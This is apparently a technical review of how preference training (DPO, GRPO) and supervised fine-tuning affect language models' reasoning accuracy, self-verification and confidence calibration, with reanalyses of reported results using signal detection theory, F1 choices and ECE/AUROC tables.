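If one model writes every chosen answer and another every rejected one, the student can learn to tell the two models apart without learning what makes an answer better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put a number on this. If a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen generator's answers and $p_r$ of the other's, guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

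$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For example, if the larger model boxes its final answer in 80% of solutions and the smaller one in 30%, the box alone identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time. Such a clue is not weakened by adding more data from the same two models, but it is weakened by using many generators if each sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one.

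Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small model from the Allen Institute, on judged answers from many models and, separately, on answers from several fixed pairs of models. The judged data raised its average score by 4.8 points and its GSM8K score by 6.3. The fixed pairs lowered the average by 0.1 and raised GSM8K by 0.5. The two kinds of data differ in both the number of generators and the use of a judge, but adding generators without a judge closed part of the gap for most student models.

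Geng and colleagues had obtained a different result with the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where Qwen 3B over 1.5B reached an average of 55.0 and the judged data 54.8. They used the pair that had already done best on Tülu, and the choice of pair matters. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), a 7B-over-3B pairing of search models lowered the student's score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. That study also compared the generators' answers with an answer key and could rank only about a fifth of the pairs, mostly because both answers in the rest were wrong. Labelling by model size can therefore produce many pairs in which both answers are wrong and nobody has checked which is closer.

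*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the Allen Institute's next model, reports that better generators alone did not improve the older judged recipe, but widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers did. Judged pairs and pairs labelled by model size improved different benchmarks, and combining them worked best.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that, for long reasoning, preference pairs from a 7B and a 3B model improved Nvidia's reasoning model Nemotron-8B about as much as pairs of verified correct and incorrect answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse. Replacing the 7B model with larger ones steadily raised science and code scores but barely changed mathematics scores.

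Lee and colleagues then took all the answers from one 4B model and varied only whether the preferred and rejected answers in each pair were correct. Nemotron-8B's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% with right-over-wrong pairs and to 71.9% with wrong-over-wrong pairs. Even pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one produced a gain. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning. However, the differences are small, and a general effect of training on mathematical solutions could also explain the gains. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversing the labels removed the gain.

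### Two reasoning studies from 2024

Two earlier studies kept a correct solution as the chosen response in each pair. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang and colleagues continued the GSM8K training described earlier for several rounds, using the updated model to write new solutions each time. They did the same on two other benchmarks. The likelihood term in the table is the SFT term they added to the DPO loss, averaged over the solution's tokens.

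| Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

On GSM8K, doubling the number of pairs in round 1 gave 74.8% accuracy, while a second round with fresh solutions gave 78.0%, so updating the generator helped more than adding data. The gains then shrank to 3.1 and 0.5 points over the next two rounds. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 5,000 over three rounds because the model got fewer questions wrong.

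Later results suggest that both parts of this recipe matter less in some settings. Geng and colleagues gained 11 points on MATH with a length-normalised DPO loss alone, so the likelihood term is not always necessary. Pang and colleagues had themselves questioned whether answers from other models would need it. Lee and colleagues measured small differences, which suggests that correctness labels matter less for a model that already solves most of the problems.

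In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) built pairs from single steps of GSM8K's human-written solutions. The chosen answer was the correct next step. The rejected answer was either that step with its digits randomised or a next step written by a weaker model. They randomised the digits in the weaker model's step too, since it might otherwise have been valid. They trained Falcon2-11B, which scored 54.7% on GSM8K before training and 55.4% after SFT.

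DPO with corrupted digits raised the score to 58.9%, and using three corrupted versions of each step raised it to 59.3%. With steps from Llama-7B the score was 56.1%, and with steps from the smaller Gemma-2B it was 53.7%, below the untrained model. Using three Gemma steps for each correct one lowered it further, to 51.4%. Corrupting digits also added 3.5 points on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, but that is only nine more correct answers out of 254.

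The later work on style offers a likely explanation for Gemma's poor results. A person wrote every chosen step and Gemma wrote every rejected one, so a model could learn to tell them apart by wording alone. A step with corrupted digits has the same wording as the correct one, so the model can only use the numbers. Lahlou and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Llama-7B's steps should have had the same flaw.

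### Calibration and majority votes

Geng, Pan, Wang, Pang, Lahlou and their colleagues reported accuracy or win rates, but none measured calibration. The closest evidence is the majority vote that Pang and colleagues took over 32 sampled solutions. A vote corrects an error only if the right answer is more common among the samples than any wrong one.

On GSM8K, voting removed a net 34% of the errors before training and 39% after it. On ARC-Challenge, the share fell from 23% to 9%. After training, the model's samples may have agreed more often on the same wrong option, which would make agreement a poorer confidence signal. The questions the model still got wrong after training may also have been harder.

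## Learning to solve and learning to check: two DPO runs on school mathematics

Majority votes give only indirect evidence of whether a model can recognise its own mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) tested this more directly by training two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and having each check its own answers. The solution-trained model learned from pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, and the verdict-trained model learned from pairs of verdicts on proposed answers.

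### Building the pairs

The model generated the training data before either DPO run. It made up to five attempts at each of 2,000 GSM8K problems, and a program compared the final numbers with the answer key. In each solution pair, the chosen response was a correct solution and the rejected response was an incorrect one. For the verdict pairs, the model saw a problem and a candidate answer, reasoned about whether the answer was correct, and ended with PASS if it judged the answer correct or FAIL if it did not. The chosen response was the one with the right verdict.

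Llama-3.1-8B solves most GSM8K problems, so five attempts at a problem often contain no mistake. If it got 83% of attempts right, as it later did in testing, at most about 60% of problems can have had a wrong solution among the five. Each run used roughly 1,900 pairs (119 steps of 16). If each problem supplied one pair, at least 700 or so of the solution pairs contained no real mistake. Nikazad and Ramanujan gave pairs with a real wrong solution 1.2 times the usual weight, which suggests that the other pairs used artificial ones. A model can learn to reject a generic error message without getting better at mathematics, and they note that artificial mistakes of this kind may not resemble real ones.

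The reported training loss fell from about 7 to near zero in a single pass through the data, which also suggests that many pairs were easy to tell apart. The starting value is odd because DPO's loss on a pair begins at 0.693, and the extra weight can raise that only to 0.83. Either the logged figure is a sum over several pairs, or the code computes something other than the printed formula.

### The two-stage test

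In the first stage of the test, each model wrote a solution, using moderately random sampling. In the second, the same model received the problem and its own final answer, without the working, and had to say PASS or FAIL. Unlike the yes/no self-checks described earlier, this verdict is not a probability, so it cannot be used to compute an ECE.

The main measures are accuracy, the flagging rate and the false-alarm rate. The flagging rate, which the paper calls the acknowledgement rate, is the share of a model's wrong answers that it marks FAIL. The false-alarm rate is the share of its correct answers that it marks FAIL. The paper gives only percentages, but whole-number counts reproduce all of them:

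| | Untrained | Solution-trained | Verdict-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test problems | 350 | 350 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Own errors flagged | 67.8% (40 of 59) | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 46.3% (19 of 41) |
| Correct answers flagged | 13.4% (39 of 291) | 10.2% (31 of 303) | 4.3% (9 of 209) |
| Errors that passed | 19 | 26 | 22 |
| Passed answers that were correct | 93.0% | 91.3% | 90.1% |

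Solution training reduced errors from 59 to 47 but raised the number that passed the check from 19 to 26. Someone who discarded every flagged answer and trusted the rest would therefore have trusted more wrong answers after training. With the verdict-trained model, 22 errors passed the check in a smaller sample, equivalent to about 31 in 350.

The samples are small, and some of these differences could be due to chance. The accuracy gain from solution training is 12 answers in 350, or 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7 points if the two samples are independent. If both models answered the same problems and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 1.9 points, still more than half the gain. The rise from 19 to 26 unflagged errors is about one standard error.

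The fall in the flagging rate after solution training is harder to dismiss. The rate fell by 23 points, with a standard error of 9.5. Bowyer and colleagues warn against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and these rates come from 59 and 47 errors. An exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives about a 2% chance of a gap this large if the true rates were equal. The firmest result in the study is the drop in the verdict-trained model's false-alarm rate, which was 9 points with a standard error of 2.4.

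### A higher threshold or weaker discrimination

A checker can flag fewer errors because it has become more reluctant to flag anything, or because it has become worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no judgements, provides separate estimates of the two effects. It assumes that each check produces a suspicion score and that the checker flags every answer whose score is above a threshold. It also assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, with the curve for wrong answers centred higher.

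Let $H$ be the flagging rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The function $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad t = -z(F)$$

Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A $d'$ of zero means the checker cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The threshold, $t$, is measured from the centre of the curve for right answers. For the untrained model, $z(0.678) = 0.46$ and $z(0.134) = -1.11$, so $d'$ is 1.57 and $t$ is 1.11.

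| | Discrimination $d'$ (standard error) | Threshold $t$ | Flagging rate if $d'$ had stayed at 1.57 | Actual flagging rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 1.57 (0.19) | 1.11 | 68% | 68% |
| Solution-trained | 1.13 (0.21) | 1.27 | 62% | 45% |
| Verdict-trained | 1.62 (0.25) | 1.72 | 44% | 46% |

Verdict training left discrimination about the same but raised the threshold for flagging. The higher threshold alone would have cut the flagging rate to 44%, close to the observed 46%. So training mostly made the model more likely to output PASS, which meant it flagged fewer correct answers but also missed more errors.

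For the solution-trained model, the higher threshold accounts for only 6 points of the 23-point fall, and weaker discrimination accounts for the rest. If the two curves are normal, the three values of $d'$ correspond to AUROCs of 0.87, 0.79 and 0.87.

This is the best reading of the numbers, but it is uncertain. The drop in $d'$ after solution training is 0.43, with a standard error of 0.28. Many psychologists measure the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves instead. On that measure, solution training raised the threshold by 0.38, with a standard error of 0.14, so the evidence for a greater readiness to pass is stronger than the evidence for lost discrimination. One flagging rate and one false-alarm rate per model are also too little data to test the assumption that the curves have equal widths. Recording the probability of PASS for each answer would give a range of thresholds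 and settle the question.

### The F1 score and the choice of positive class

Nikazad and Ramanujan summarise each checker with an F1 score, which they call verification calibration. It does not measure calibration in the sense of confidence matching accuracy. F1 combines two shares: how many of the flagged cases are real, and how many of the real cases the checker finds. In terms of counts,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

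where $TP$ is the number of true positives, $FP$ false positives and $FN$ false negatives. As *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* explains, the score depends on which class counts as positive.

The paper's printed F1 formula makes PASS the positive class, but the scores it reports for the untrained model (0.580) and the solution-trained model (0.424) match FAIL as the positive class. For the untrained model, treating PASS as positive gives 252 true positives (correct answers passed), 19 false positives and 39 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.897. Treating FAIL as positive gives 40 true positives, 39 false positives and 19 false negatives, for an F1 of 80/138, which rounds to 0.580.

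| Positive class | Untrained | Solution-trained | Verdict-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAIL (matches the reported scores) | 0.580 | 0.424 | 0.551 |
| PASS (the printed formula) | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.928 |

The choice of formula reverses the ranking. Under the printed formula, the verdict-trained model comes first, and the solution-trained model scores slightly above the untrained one. The paper's results table gives no F1 score for the verdict-trained model.

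FAIL is the more sensible positive class for a study of error detection, because a checker can get a high F1 with PASS as positive without detecting any errors. A checker that passed every answer would score 0.908 on the untrained model's answers and 0.928 on the solution-trained model's, higher than the real checker in both cases. However, F1 with FAIL as positive tends to fall when errors become rarer. If the solution-trained model had kept the untrained model's flagging and false-alarm rates, its F1 would still have dropped from 0.580 to about 0.53.

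### Why fewer errors were flagged

Nikazad and Ramanujan did not expect the flagging rate to fall, and they offer three explanations. Preference training may reduce the variety of a model's outputs and make it more confident in the ones it favours. The training data also labels chosen responses as correct, and the resulting confidence may extend to answers that do not warrant it. Finally, low sampling temperatures may amplify the effect.

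Temperature is the weakest of these. DPO trains on stored answers and draws no samples during training, and the test procedure used the same temperatures for all three models. Temperature could therefore at most enlarge a difference that training had already made.

Reduced variety fits the design of the test better. The checker sees only the final number, so it has to solve the problem again or work backwards from the answer. If training makes the model more likely to repeat a mistake, the second attempt is more likely to confirm the first. Greater consistency would also reduce false alarms, which did fall slightly after solution training. Nikazad and Ramanujan observed that the solution-trained model often confirmed its wrong answers when checking them, while the untrained model more often found the faulty calculation. Counting how often repeated solutions gave the same wrong number before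 and after training would test this explanation directly.

Alternatively, the checker may not have changed, and the errors may have become harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers on 12 benchmarks, including GSM8K. The checkers caught fewer of the errors in answers written by stronger models. Solution training may have removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones.

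If training only removed errors, the loss of easily detected ones cannot fully explain the drop in the flagging rate. Even if the untrained model had flagged all 12 of the eliminated errors, the rate would have fallen only from 40 in 59 (68%) to 28 in 47 (60%), with 19 errors still unflagged. The observed rate was 45%. But a model that samples its solutions at random also makes new mistakes, and these may have been harder to detect. To tell whether the checker got worse or the errors got harder to detect, every checker would have to judge the same fixed set of answers.

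Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used GRPO to train three Qwen2.5 models either to solve problems or to judge their own solutions. They then had them all judge solutions from a separate model.

| Qwen2.5 model | Verdict accuracy, untrained | After solution training | After verdict training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
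| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Solution training made the 3B model worse at checking and the 7B model better, so learning to solve problems does not always reduce discrimination. The comparison is limited because GRPO may affect checking differently from DPO, and because verdict accuracy depends on both discrimination and the threshold.

### What verdict training rewards

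Nikazad and Ramanujan describe the verdict-trained model as a well-calibrated verifier because it rarely rejects a correct answer. Its FAIL verdicts were right 68% of the time, compared with 51% for the untrained model. But its PASS verdicts became less reliable, falling from 93.0% to 90.1% correct.

Training on correct verdicts should produce this shift towards PASS if most of the answers are correct, and the untrained model was right on about five problems in six. At the untrained model's discrimination of 1.57, a threshold of about 1.80 gives the most correct verdicts. Verdict training raised the threshold from 1.11 to 1.72. The share of correct verdicts rose from 83.4% to 87.6%, even though the model flagged fewer of its errors.

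The paper does not report how many verdict pairs had PASS as the chosen verdict. If the pairs followed the model's natural mix of right and wrong answers, PASS was chosen in most of them, and the model could have learned to favour PASS without checking more carefully. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) warns that unbalanced data can make a checker rely on how common each verdict is, and its training used equal numbers of each. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a verifier trained by reinforcement learning on unbalanced data soon marked nearly everything false.

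Chen and colleagues also balanced right and wrong answers in every batch, which may partly explain why their verdict training worked better. Their verdict-trained models solved about as many mathematics problems as their solution-trained ones, averaging 21.7% against 20.2% at 1.5B, 29.5% against 28.5% at 3B, and 38.4% against 38.9% at 7B. Nikazad and Ramanujan, by contrast, conclude that learning to check does not transfer to solving. But they measured a gain of 0.5 points with a standard error of about 3, so the true gain could be several points. Their run was also far shorter, with about 1,900 stored pairs, while the Qwen models trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 128 fresh answers.

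### One benchmark and one model

Some of the recorded errors may reflect faulty questions rather than mistakes by the model. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 300 GSM8K questions, removed 26 that were badly written (for instance, self-contradictory), and corrected the answer to one more. At that rate, a sample of 350 would contain about 30 faulty questions, compared with 47 to 59 recorded errors. A model that gives a sensible answer to a faulty question and then judges that answer correct would count as having missed its own mistake. A more accurate model makes fewer real errors, so these cases would make up a larger share of its recorded errors and could lower its flagging rate.

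The balance between discrimination and threshold also varies with the model and the task. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B check its own answers to trivia questions. Gemma's $d'$ of 1.67 was close to that of the untrained Llama, but it approved answers much more readily, passing 98% of correct answers and 68% of wrong ones. When it checked planted wrong answers, $d'$ ranged from 2.57 for plausible ones to 5.08 for unrelated ones, so $d'$ depends heavily on the type of error tested.

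Training can improve discrimination on one task and weaken it on another. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training lowered $d'$ by an average of 0.34. When they judged whether negated statements were true, it corrected poor answers from several of the base models. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the authorship judgements changed during SFT, before any preference training. Nikazad and Ramanujan did not run SFT on the same solutions, so their experiment cannot show whether the fall in flagging is specific to training on preference pairs or would follow any further training on GSM8K.

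## Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO compared on the same data

To tell whether preference training in particular makes a model's confidence less reliable, researchers need to train the same model in other ways on the same questions. Xie and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained separate copies with SFT, DPO and GRPO, each for 1,600 steps on questions from the same seven tasks. SFT gave by far the best calibration, partly because of the loss functions and partly because of the contents of the training examples.

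### Seven tasks and two confidence signals

Four of the tasks have a fixed list of labels: CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and AG News (sorting articles into four topics). For these, confidence is the normalised label probability described earlier. The other three tasks are GSM8K and TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) with and without retrieved documents. Their confidence comes from the yes/no self-check, normalised in the same way.

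Normalising over the labels can change which of two answers looks more certain, because raw probability reflects uncertainty about the answer's format as well as about the answer itself. Suppose a model gives its chosen label a probability of 0.45 on one question, the other labels share 0.05, and the rest goes to words that are not labels. On a second question, the chosen label gets 0.60 and the other labels share 0.30. The second answer has the higher raw probability, but the normalised confidence is 0.90 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

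For Google's Gemma-3-4B, normalising alone raised the average AUROC from 0.538, barely better than chance, to 0.748. On BoolQ it rose from 0.457 to 0.788. The gain for Qwen3-4B was smaller, from 0.755 to 0.806, and GLM-4 9B gained almost nothing. Xie and colleagues write that normalised confidence did better on every model and task, but in their table it is slightly lower in 5 of 35 cases, by at most 0.018.

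### The best verdict under each loss

Xie and colleagues argue that SFT, a form of maximum-likelihood training, matches the frequencies in the data, while GRPO and DPO sharpen the probabilities. The yes/no check is convenient for testing this because it has only two possible outputs. For a group of answers that the model cannot tell apart, let $q$ be the share that is correct and $p$ the probability of "Yes".

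SFT on correct verdicts minimises

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. This log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

GRPO gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, so the average reward is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model outputs "Yes" and $q$ is the fraction of answers that are correct. This is linear in $p$, so it is highest at $p = 1$ whenever more than half of the answers are correct. With 70% correct, a model that always outputs "Yes" averages 0.70, while one that outputs "Yes" 70% of the time averages 0.58. A strong penalty for diverging from the reference model could hold $p$ below 1, but the penalty coefficient in this run was 0.001, too small to make a practical difference.

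For DPO, each pair prefers the correct verdict to the incorrect one, and the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability, this gives $p = q$, the same as SFT. But Xie and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, which makes the exponent 20. If 55% of the answers are correct, the best confidence is 98%, and if 70% are correct, the odds of "Yes" are 23 million to one. A small $\beta$ therefore causes much of the sharpening that they attribute to preference comparisons themselves. These are the values at convergence, and a run of 1,600 steps may stop well short of them.

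### What maximum likelihood assumes about the data

The result for SFT may not hold if the model memorises its training data. Each training question has one correct answer, so a model that memorised them all would give every correct answer a probability near 1 and have an even lower loss. Frequencies such as 70% appear only across questions that the model cannot tell apart. Memorisation was unlikely in this run, which made at most about one and a half passes through the data, but longer training increases the risk of overconfidence. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), the average token probability of six fine-tuned models' outputs tended to rise over ten passes whether or not the outputs had improved.

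The training questions must also resemble the test questions. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned models from several families on general instructions and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They used the same cross-entropy loss that Xie and colleagues credit with producing calibration, but the models became more overconfident. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the training data and the exam, and to a loss of variety in the models' internal features. They reduced the overconfidence with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to the others. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports worse calibration after instruction tuning in every language tested.

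*Confident in a Confidence Score* measured how well 12 confidence signals ranked outputs by quality on translation, question answering and GSM8K. After SFT, the ranking was worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. This split is hard to interpret because the paper may have treated high token entropy as high confidence, when entropy is actually high if a model is unsure. The changes for token entropy are almost equal and opposite to those for token probability (−0.208 and +0.209 for one model on translation), which is consistent with such a reversal. For token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, but on GSM8K it improved only for the two largest of the six models and got worse for the other four.

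A third assumption is that training covers the token later used as the confidence signal. SFT on only correct GSM8K solutions doesn't teach the model how often it errs. Calibrating the yes/no check requires training examples of the check itself.

### Results by task

Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then AUROC, then ECE.

| Task | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
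| BoolQ | 84.4 / 0.817 / 0.149 | 89.3 / 0.839 / 0.013 | 87.7 / 0.819 / 0.120 | 89.2 / 0.761 / 0.105 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.2 / 0.803 / 0.196 | 83.5 / 0.847 / 0.014 | 80.2 / 0.786 / 0.189 | 81.8 / 0.803 / 0.172 |
| AG News | 85.6 / 0.750 / 0.132 | 90.4 / 0.842 / 0.022 | 88.8 / 0.700 / 0.108 | 89.5 / 0.751 / 0.101 |
| HellaSwag | 79.6 / 0.809 / 0.182 | 91.3 / 0.898 / 0.040 | 85.4 / 0.807 / 0.137 | 89.4 / 0.850 / 0.100 |
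| GSM8K | 92.5 / 0.773 / 0.069 | 94.6 / 0.897 / 0.030 | 94.2 / 0.799 / 0.052 | 93.8 / 0.629 / 0.047 |
| TriviaQA | 54.2 / 0.829 / 0.255 | 52.5 / 0.908 / 0.050 | 54.4 / 0.869 / 0.191 | 53.3 / 0.851 / 0.172 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 72.7 / 0.863 / 0.158 | 72.3 / 0.924 / 0.066 | 73.4 / 0.886 / 0.150 | 72.0 / 0.850 / 0.123 |
| Average | 78.2 / 0.806 / 0.163 | 82.0 / 0.879 / 0.034 | 80.6 / 0.809 / 0.135 | 81.3 / 0.785 / 0.117 |

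SFT had the highest AUROC and the lowest ECE on every task. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", which is true compared with SFT but much less so compared with the untrained model. Both methods lowered ECE on all seven tasks, and GRPO left the average AUROC about the same. DPO lowered the average AUROC, but nearly all of the drop came from GSM8K. Over the other six tasks, the average was 0.812 before training and 0.811 after DPO.

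### Lower ECE through higher accuracy

The body of the paper is more cautious than its abstract. It attributes the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO to accuracy rising towards a confidence that was already near 1. The published confidence groups allow a check of this explanation on the four label tasks. The untrained, GRPO and DPO models were overconfident in every group, so their ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy.

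| Average of four label tasks | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.820 | 0.985 | 0.165 |
| SFT | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.022 |
| GRPO | 0.855 | 0.994 | 0.139 |
| DPO | 0.875 | 0.994 | 0.120 |

GRPO and DPO raised confidence slightly but raised accuracy more, so ECE fell. SFT raised accuracy and lowered mean confidence by ten points.

On TriviaQA without documents, DPO lowered accuracy by about a point but reduced ECE from 0.255 to 0.172, so accuracy does not explain the better calibration. The untrained model's confidence jumped from near 0 to near 1 among answers that were right about 30% of the time. After DPO, the jump occurred among answers that were right about 42% of the time. Mean confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.53, matching the accuracy of 0.53. The DPO-trained model therefore gave high confidence to about the right number of answers, but it gave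 almost no answers intermediate confidence.

In other experiments too, one of ECE and AUROC has improved while the other got worse. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning for stated confidence improved ECE and the Brier score while AUROC fell, unless training began with SFT on calibrated confidence statements. *CALIBER* (2026) also warns that a method that improves only one of the two measures can make the other worse.

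### Finding GSM8K errors after DPO

The two scores diverged most on GSM8K after DPO, where ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047 while AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points, which accounts for about 0.013 of the 0.022 drop in ECE. The other 0.009 came from lower confidence in the least confident tenth of the answers.

That lower confidence did not help to find errors. The test has 1,319 problems, and the published percentages convert exactly into counts. Suppose someone rechecks the least confident fifth of each model's solutions, 262 in all:

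| | Errors in total | Errors in the least confident fifth | Share found | Errors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 99 | 53 | 54% | 46 |
| SFT | 71 | 56 | 79% | 15 |
| GRPO | 77 | 49 | 64% | 28 |
| DPO | 82 | 30 | 37% | 52 |

The DPO-trained model made fewer errors than the untrained one, but more of them would get past the reviewer. Nikazad and Ramanujan found the same pattern after training on GSM8K solutions. The drop in AUROC is about four standard errors by a rough calculation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The GRPO-trained model did slightly better than the untrained one here, although Wang, Lou and colleagues found that GRPO can make a model worse at ranking right mathematics answers above wrong ones.

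DPO largely removed the link between small differences in confidence and accuracy. Before training, nine of the ten confidence groups had an average confidence that rounds to 1.000, but accuracy still rose from 84% in the lowest of the nine to 99% in the highest, so differences too small to appear in three decimal places helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. After DPO, the same nine groups still round to 1.000, but their accuracy varies between 93% and 98% with little pattern.

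The measuring method may have contributed to the lost ranking. Xie and colleagues read only the 20 most probable tokens and treated all others as having zero probability. If training pushes "No" out of the top 20, confidence becomes exactly 1, and all such answers tie. Exact probabilities could separate them and restore some of the lost ranking, but the paper does not count the ties.

### Same questions, different training signals

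The researchers drew 5,000 training examples per task (Appendix D). They used the published labels for the label tasks. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, they sampled answers from Qwen3-4B itself and kept a correct one. This self-distillation preserved the model's own style of reasoning, and SFT accuracy on GSM8K reached 94.6%. SFT on the human-written solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%.

The training data also included examples of the yes/no self-check, built from a mixture of correct and incorrect answers. SFT trained the model directly on the right verdict, GRPO rewarded the model for giving it, and DPO trained the model to prefer it to the wrong one. In all seven tasks, SFT therefore applied a proper scoring rule to the tokens later used as the confidence signal, on questions of the same kind as those in the test. The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of such training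 works, but it had no run without the self-check examples, so it cannot show whether SFT on solutions alone would calibrate the self-check.

The DPO run was a poor test of training on right-over-wrong pairs, because every rejected answer on GSM8K and TriviaQA was an empty string. A model can lower the loss on such a pair by making an empty answer even less likely, without learning to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. Only the self-check pairs and the label tasks contrasted right with wrong, and there the whole change in probability falls on one or a few tokens. With $\beta = 0.05$, lowering the loss on a yes/no pair from 0.693 to 0.60 requires the odds of the right verdict to grow fiftyfold, which raises a confidence of 50% to 98%. In a worked solution, the change would be spread over hundreds of tokens.

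DPO also had less training than SFT, with 16 pairs per step instead of 32 examples and half the learning rate. The paper reports one run of each method, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been through reinforcement learning, and its mean confidence on the label tasks was 0.985, which left little room for DPO or GRPO to raise it. The experiment shows that SFT can correct an overconfident model and that DPO and GRPO mostly do not. It does not show whether DPO or GRPO would damage a well-calibrated model, for instance through preference collapse, in which DPO moves almost all the probability to one option. Applying DPO and GRPO to the SFT model, which had an ECE of 0.034, would have tested that directly.

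### Using confidence to decide when to look something up

Xie and colleagues tested the practical value of graded confidence on TriviaQA. The model first answers from memory. If its confidence is below a threshold, the system retrieves documents, the model answers again, and the system keeps the answer with the higher confidence. A good confidence signal should trigger retrieval mainly for questions that the model would otherwise get wrong.

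| Model | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.01 | 21.5% | 7.9 |
| Untrained | 0.10 | 25.0% | 9.1 |
| Untrained | 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.6 |
| Untrained | Always retrieve | 100% | 17.8 |
| SFT | 0.10 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| SFT | 0.20 | 19.4% | 8.3 |
| SFT | 0.70 | 57.6% | 18.8 |
| SFT | Always retrieve | 100% | 19.8 |

With the SFT model, adjusting the confidence threshold controls how often the system retrieves documents. At 0.70, it retrieves them for 58% of the questions and gets 95% of the largest possible gain. With the untrained model, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.90 changes the retrieval rate by only nine percentage points, because few answers have a confidence between those values.

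The SFT model has a smaller advantage in choosing which questions to use retrieval for. At similar retrieval rates of about 20%, each percentage point of retrieval added 0.43 points of accuracy for the SFT model and 0.37 for the untrained one. The untrained model might also have been easier to control with a different kind of threshold. Six of its ten TriviaQA groups have a confidence that rounds to 1.000, but accuracy across those six rises from 45% to 94%. Retrieving for the least confident 58% of answers, whatever their confidence values, would have used the ranking that rounding hides. The researchers did not try this or run the retrieval test on the DPO or GRPO models.

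### Decision tasks and unfamiliar data

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained each model on either 500 questions from CommonsenseQA or 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, which the model had to label safe or unsafe. They then tested it on the same benchmark and on a related one not used in training, either OpenBookQA (science questions) or XSTest (safety prompts). They measured confidence as the probability of the final decision token. The table averages their results over both tasks and all three models.

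| | Same benchmark: accuracy / ECE | Unfamiliar benchmark: accuracy / ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 77.2 / 0.209 | 83.0 / 0.156 |
| SFT | 81.4 / 0.058 | 85.0 / 0.068 |
| GRPO | 84.1 / 0.150 | 87.9 / 0.115 |

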